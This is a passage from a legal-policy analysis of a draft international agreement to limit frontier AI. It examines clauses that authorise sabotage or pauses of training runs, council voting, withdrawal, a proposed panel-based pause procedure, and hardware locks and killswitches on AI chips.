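The clause permits measures ranging from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware. As with any advance consent, B's signature would probably cover a pause but not a strike its government opposed at the time. Because the clause permits both, a conflict with the ban on force could void the whole agreement, including the cap.

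The draft limits A's conduct unevenly. A must minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That wording could not excuse A for violating patients' right to life. The draft also forbids annexation and "permanent occupation" but does not mention temporary occupation, and a government would call almost any occupation temporary at the start.

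The draft clause would require A to publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the targets and sets out when it will stop. Unlike secret sabotage, this would help B understand what it has to do. But A would not have to demand compliance before acting, and it could delay the statement until "security permits", with no final deadline. If A used force in self-defence, it would have to report to the Security Council as well as publish the statement.

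Protective Actions end when the coalition of parties certifies that the dangerous activities have ceased, when B verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when A decides that the threat has passed. This could be more lenient toward A than the ordinary rule, under which A must end a countermeasure as soon as B complies. The United States and China can each veto decisions of the agreement's technical body, so if A were one of them, it might block the certificate that would end its own operation.

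The other parties, including B, promise not to answer a "measured" Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions, so B would give up even retorsion, such as cutting trade with A. The promise covers only operations that meet Article XII's requirements, so B could still retaliate if it showed that A's evidence was not credible. The promise probably could not remove B's right to defend itself if A's operation amounted to an armed attack, and it would not bind B's allies outside the treaty or stop the Security Council from calling the operation an act of aggression.

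Finally, the Executive Council reviews whether each operation was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it finds against A, it can require A to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware, and can call for sanctions. The draft does not mention compensation, so B might receive none if A relied on credible evidence that turned out to be wrong.

### What if the accused state sits on the council?

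Under Article XI, an accused state must first acknowledge the complaint and clarify the matter, within the deadlines given earlier. If that does not resolve the complaint, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The Council can require a violator to hand over hardware, or recommend Protective Actions. But all its "proactive" decisions need consensus, and no rule requires an accused member to abstain.

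If B is China, it could therefore block an inspection of its own data centre, a finding that it broke the agreement, and a call for sanctions. The United States could do the same. Together, they could order any other party to give up its chips, and that party would have no vote. A council member could also veto a finding that its own sabotage was disproportionate.

A deadlock would not prevent sabotage, because Article XII lets each party act without a finding or recommendation from the Council. Scher and colleagues hope that the deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. In a dispute between the United States and China, each would act on its own judgement, though both would at least be well informed, since the technical body must share everything it receives with them. State C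 could also act under Article XII, but would not have the same right to that information.

Excluding the accused from the vote would not work with only two members. If China could not vote on an American complaint, the United States would decide its own complaint, and if neither could vote, nobody could decide it.

The If Anyone Builds It version avoids this problem with a council of 15, consisting of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states. Most decisions need only a majority, so the other members could outvote B. Scher and colleagues preferred a small council because fewer governments would have to agree to changes, and because the United States and China lead in AI. Another reason for a small council is that these two countries may be unwilling to join a body that could authorise sabotage against them by majority vote.

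### Should the treaty mention sabotage at all?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could leave enforcement implicit, as similar agreements often do. They made it explicit because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when states know what will happen if they cheat. Spelling out the rules also let them add limits to prevent misuse.

If the treaty did not mention sabotage, A would still have its ordinary right to take countermeasures, which may already cover a careful pause. Governments might also find such a treaty easier to ratify. But A and B could then end up arguing during the run about who may act, whether A may stop the run directly and how much warning A must give.

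An explicit clause may also deter less than its supporters hope. MIRI's 2025 essay on deterrence argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. It draws on tabletop exercises in which players repeatedly had the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects, which slowed both but halted neither. A few exercises are weak evidence, but they suggest that B might accept the risk of a delay. The essay recommends drawing the line earlier and at something easier to monitor, such as chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in data centres.

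The parties could also be explicit only about pauses, where their consent can change the legal result, and leave military strikes out.

### Can the agreement bind states outside it?

Article XII allows Protective Actions against non-parties as well as parties. C therefore promises not to punish A for acting against State D, but A gains no new rights against D. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any such obligation expressly in writing. A would still need a legal ground outside the agreement, such as necessity, to sabotage a run in D.

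The parties can also put pressure on D through retorsion, such as refusing to sell it AI chips, or offer it access to chips if it accepts monitoring. D could also accept some of the rules without joining. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and admits international inspectors. A similar declaration by D might bind it to the cap, but would amount to consent to sabotage only if D clearly said so.

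A state that leaves the agreement is in a different position, because it once consented. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. After withdrawing, it "remains subject to Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

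Article 70 of the Vienna Convention frees a withdrawing state from its future obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, so the rule on third states does not settle whether this works. Many investment treaties, for example, protect existing investments for ten or more years after a state leaves. B could therefore consent, while still a party, to pauses of its training runs for a fixed period after withdrawal. But its consent to the use of force is no more likely to survive withdrawal than to survive an objection B makes while still a party.

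Article XV's wording makes A's case weaker than it could be. It describes the withdrawn state as a non-party and sets no time limit, so B could argue that the draft merely claims a power over all outsiders, which the parties do not have. A better clause would say that each party consents to specified measures for a fixed period, such as five years, after it leaves. A would need that consent because the cap would no longer bind B, so a new run would not be a breach that justified countermeasures.

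Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council acted under its own powers, which do not depend on that treaty. The case is a better warning about disputed exits, because the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). If A and B disagreed about whether B had left the agreement, they would also disagree about which rules applied.

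The length of notice matters too, because B remains bound by the cap until the notice expires. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider was catching up. Miotti's treaty would require six months. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, which gives the other parties more time to secure B's chips, but some governments may refuse to join an agreement so hard to leave. If B gave notice and then kept its chips, it would breach Article XV while still a party, and A could take countermeasures over that breach even after B had left.

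### How could the parties write a better clause?

The first change would be to remove force from the clause. Putting pauses and strikes in separate paragraphs would not be enough, because the whole treaty could still be void. The main treaty should authorise only measures below the level of force and leave the Charter's rules on force unchanged. Parties that still wanted to agree on strikes could do so in a separate treaty, which a court could reject without voiding the cap. The earlier version was also written with the expectation that several treaties would cover its subjects.

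Next, the clause should name a trigger that both A and B can recognise. This could be a finding that a run has exceeded the cap, or B's refusal to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, which A can prove without knowing what is inside. Neither trigger requires evidence that B was aiming at superintelligence.

A standing panel should make the decision, rather than A. It could have five technical and legal experts on call, none from A or B, who would decide by majority within 24 hours. If they missed the deadline, A would keep its ordinary right to take countermeasures, so B would gain nothing by obstructing the panel. The parties should also choose in advance which states may carry out a pause.

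The central provision might read:

> If the panel finds that a training run in a party's territory has exceeded the cap, or that the party has refused inspectors access to a suspected site for 24 hours, the party has 12 hours to comply. If it does not, it consents to a state listed in the annex interrupting AI training at that site for up to ten days. The interruption may not damage hardware, delete the last usable copy of a model or stop other work.

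The acting state, A, would keep a log of what it did and give the panel a sealed copy within a day. Sealing the log would protect A's methods from B, though A would still have to trust the panel with them. Different experts would review the operation within a month. A fund would pay the developer for the lost computing if the panel had been wrong, and A would pay if it had gone beyond the panel's decision.

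Each safeguard adds delay. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 chips and assumes the longest route, in which inspectors first ask for access.

| Safeguard | Delay before a pause | Training done in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors ask for access | 24 hours | 3.4 times the cap |
| The panel decides | 24 hours | 3.4 times the cap |
| B has a last chance to comply | 12 hours | 1.7 times the cap |
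| Limits on targets and duration | None, but A needs a new decision after ten days | None |
| Log and later review | None, if A prepares the log in advance | None |
| Compensation fund | None, once the parties have paid into it | None |
| Separate rules on force | None for a pause, but a strike might wait indefinitely for the Security Council | None for a pause |

The total delay is 60 hours, during which the chips could do about 8.6 times as much training as the cap allows. That would be too late to stop a small violation, but a run heading for a hundred times the cap would still have about nine-tenths of its computing left to do. The procedure would take a third as long as the steps in MIRI's draft could take, although Article XII lets A skip those steps.

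The parties could let one panel member order a 48-hour pause in an emergency, which would lapse unless the other members confirmed it. MIRI's draft similarly lets the head of the technical body change the draft's training limits alone for up to thirty days. Acting faster would mean relying on weaker evidence. Pausing 100,000 chips for 48 hours costs about $14.4 million, and if the only evidence was a single alarm, about 51 per cent of pauses would stop a lawful run. The fund would then need an average of $7.3 million per pause, more than the $4.3 million for a ten-day pause based on two independent alarms.

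### Could the parties switch chips off by agreement?

The parties might avoid sabotage altogether if the chips had a built-in way to stop a run. Scher and colleagues suggest three options, none of which is in the draft. The United States and China could install mutual killswitches, so that either could permanently shut off the other's large clusters. Chip makers could fit new chips with hardware locks that need regular approval from several parties. Countries could also move important AI infrastructure to other states, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

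Hardware locks are the easiest to defend legally. Suppose that B's chips need a new licence from A and C every day, and the treaty lets them refuse one when the panel finds a violation. If A then refuses, the run stops because A has used a power that B gave it, on equipment that B agreed to install. A is carrying out the treaty and has not broken into B's network or breached any obligation, so it needs no legal excuse. If A refused a licence without a finding from the panel, A would be in breach.

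A killswitch that permanently disabled the chips would be harder to defend. B would lose the same hardware as in an attack, and would probably object when A used the switch. A could reply that B itself had installed the switch, which is much stronger evidence of consent than a general clause about military action. But the parties could avoid this dispute by choosing a reversible lock.

A lock would also be faster. With daily licences, a run would stop within 24 hours of a refusal, and the developer would keep its model. The parties could still require a panel's finding first, with the same delay as before. Without that requirement, any state whose approval was necessary could shut down B's AI industry during an unrelated trade dispute. Governments would also worry that hackers could use the locks to disable every data centre at once.

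The main difficulty is that the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring methods probably have flaws that chip owners could exploit, so until better methods exist, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to stay off. Finke calls shared control of AI infrastructure the more favourable scenario but assumes the parties won't have it, in which case a state's main reason to comply is its reputation. Locks on new chips also wouldn't cover older chips or ones that B had hidden, so the parties would still need inspections and a clause on interrupting runs for those.
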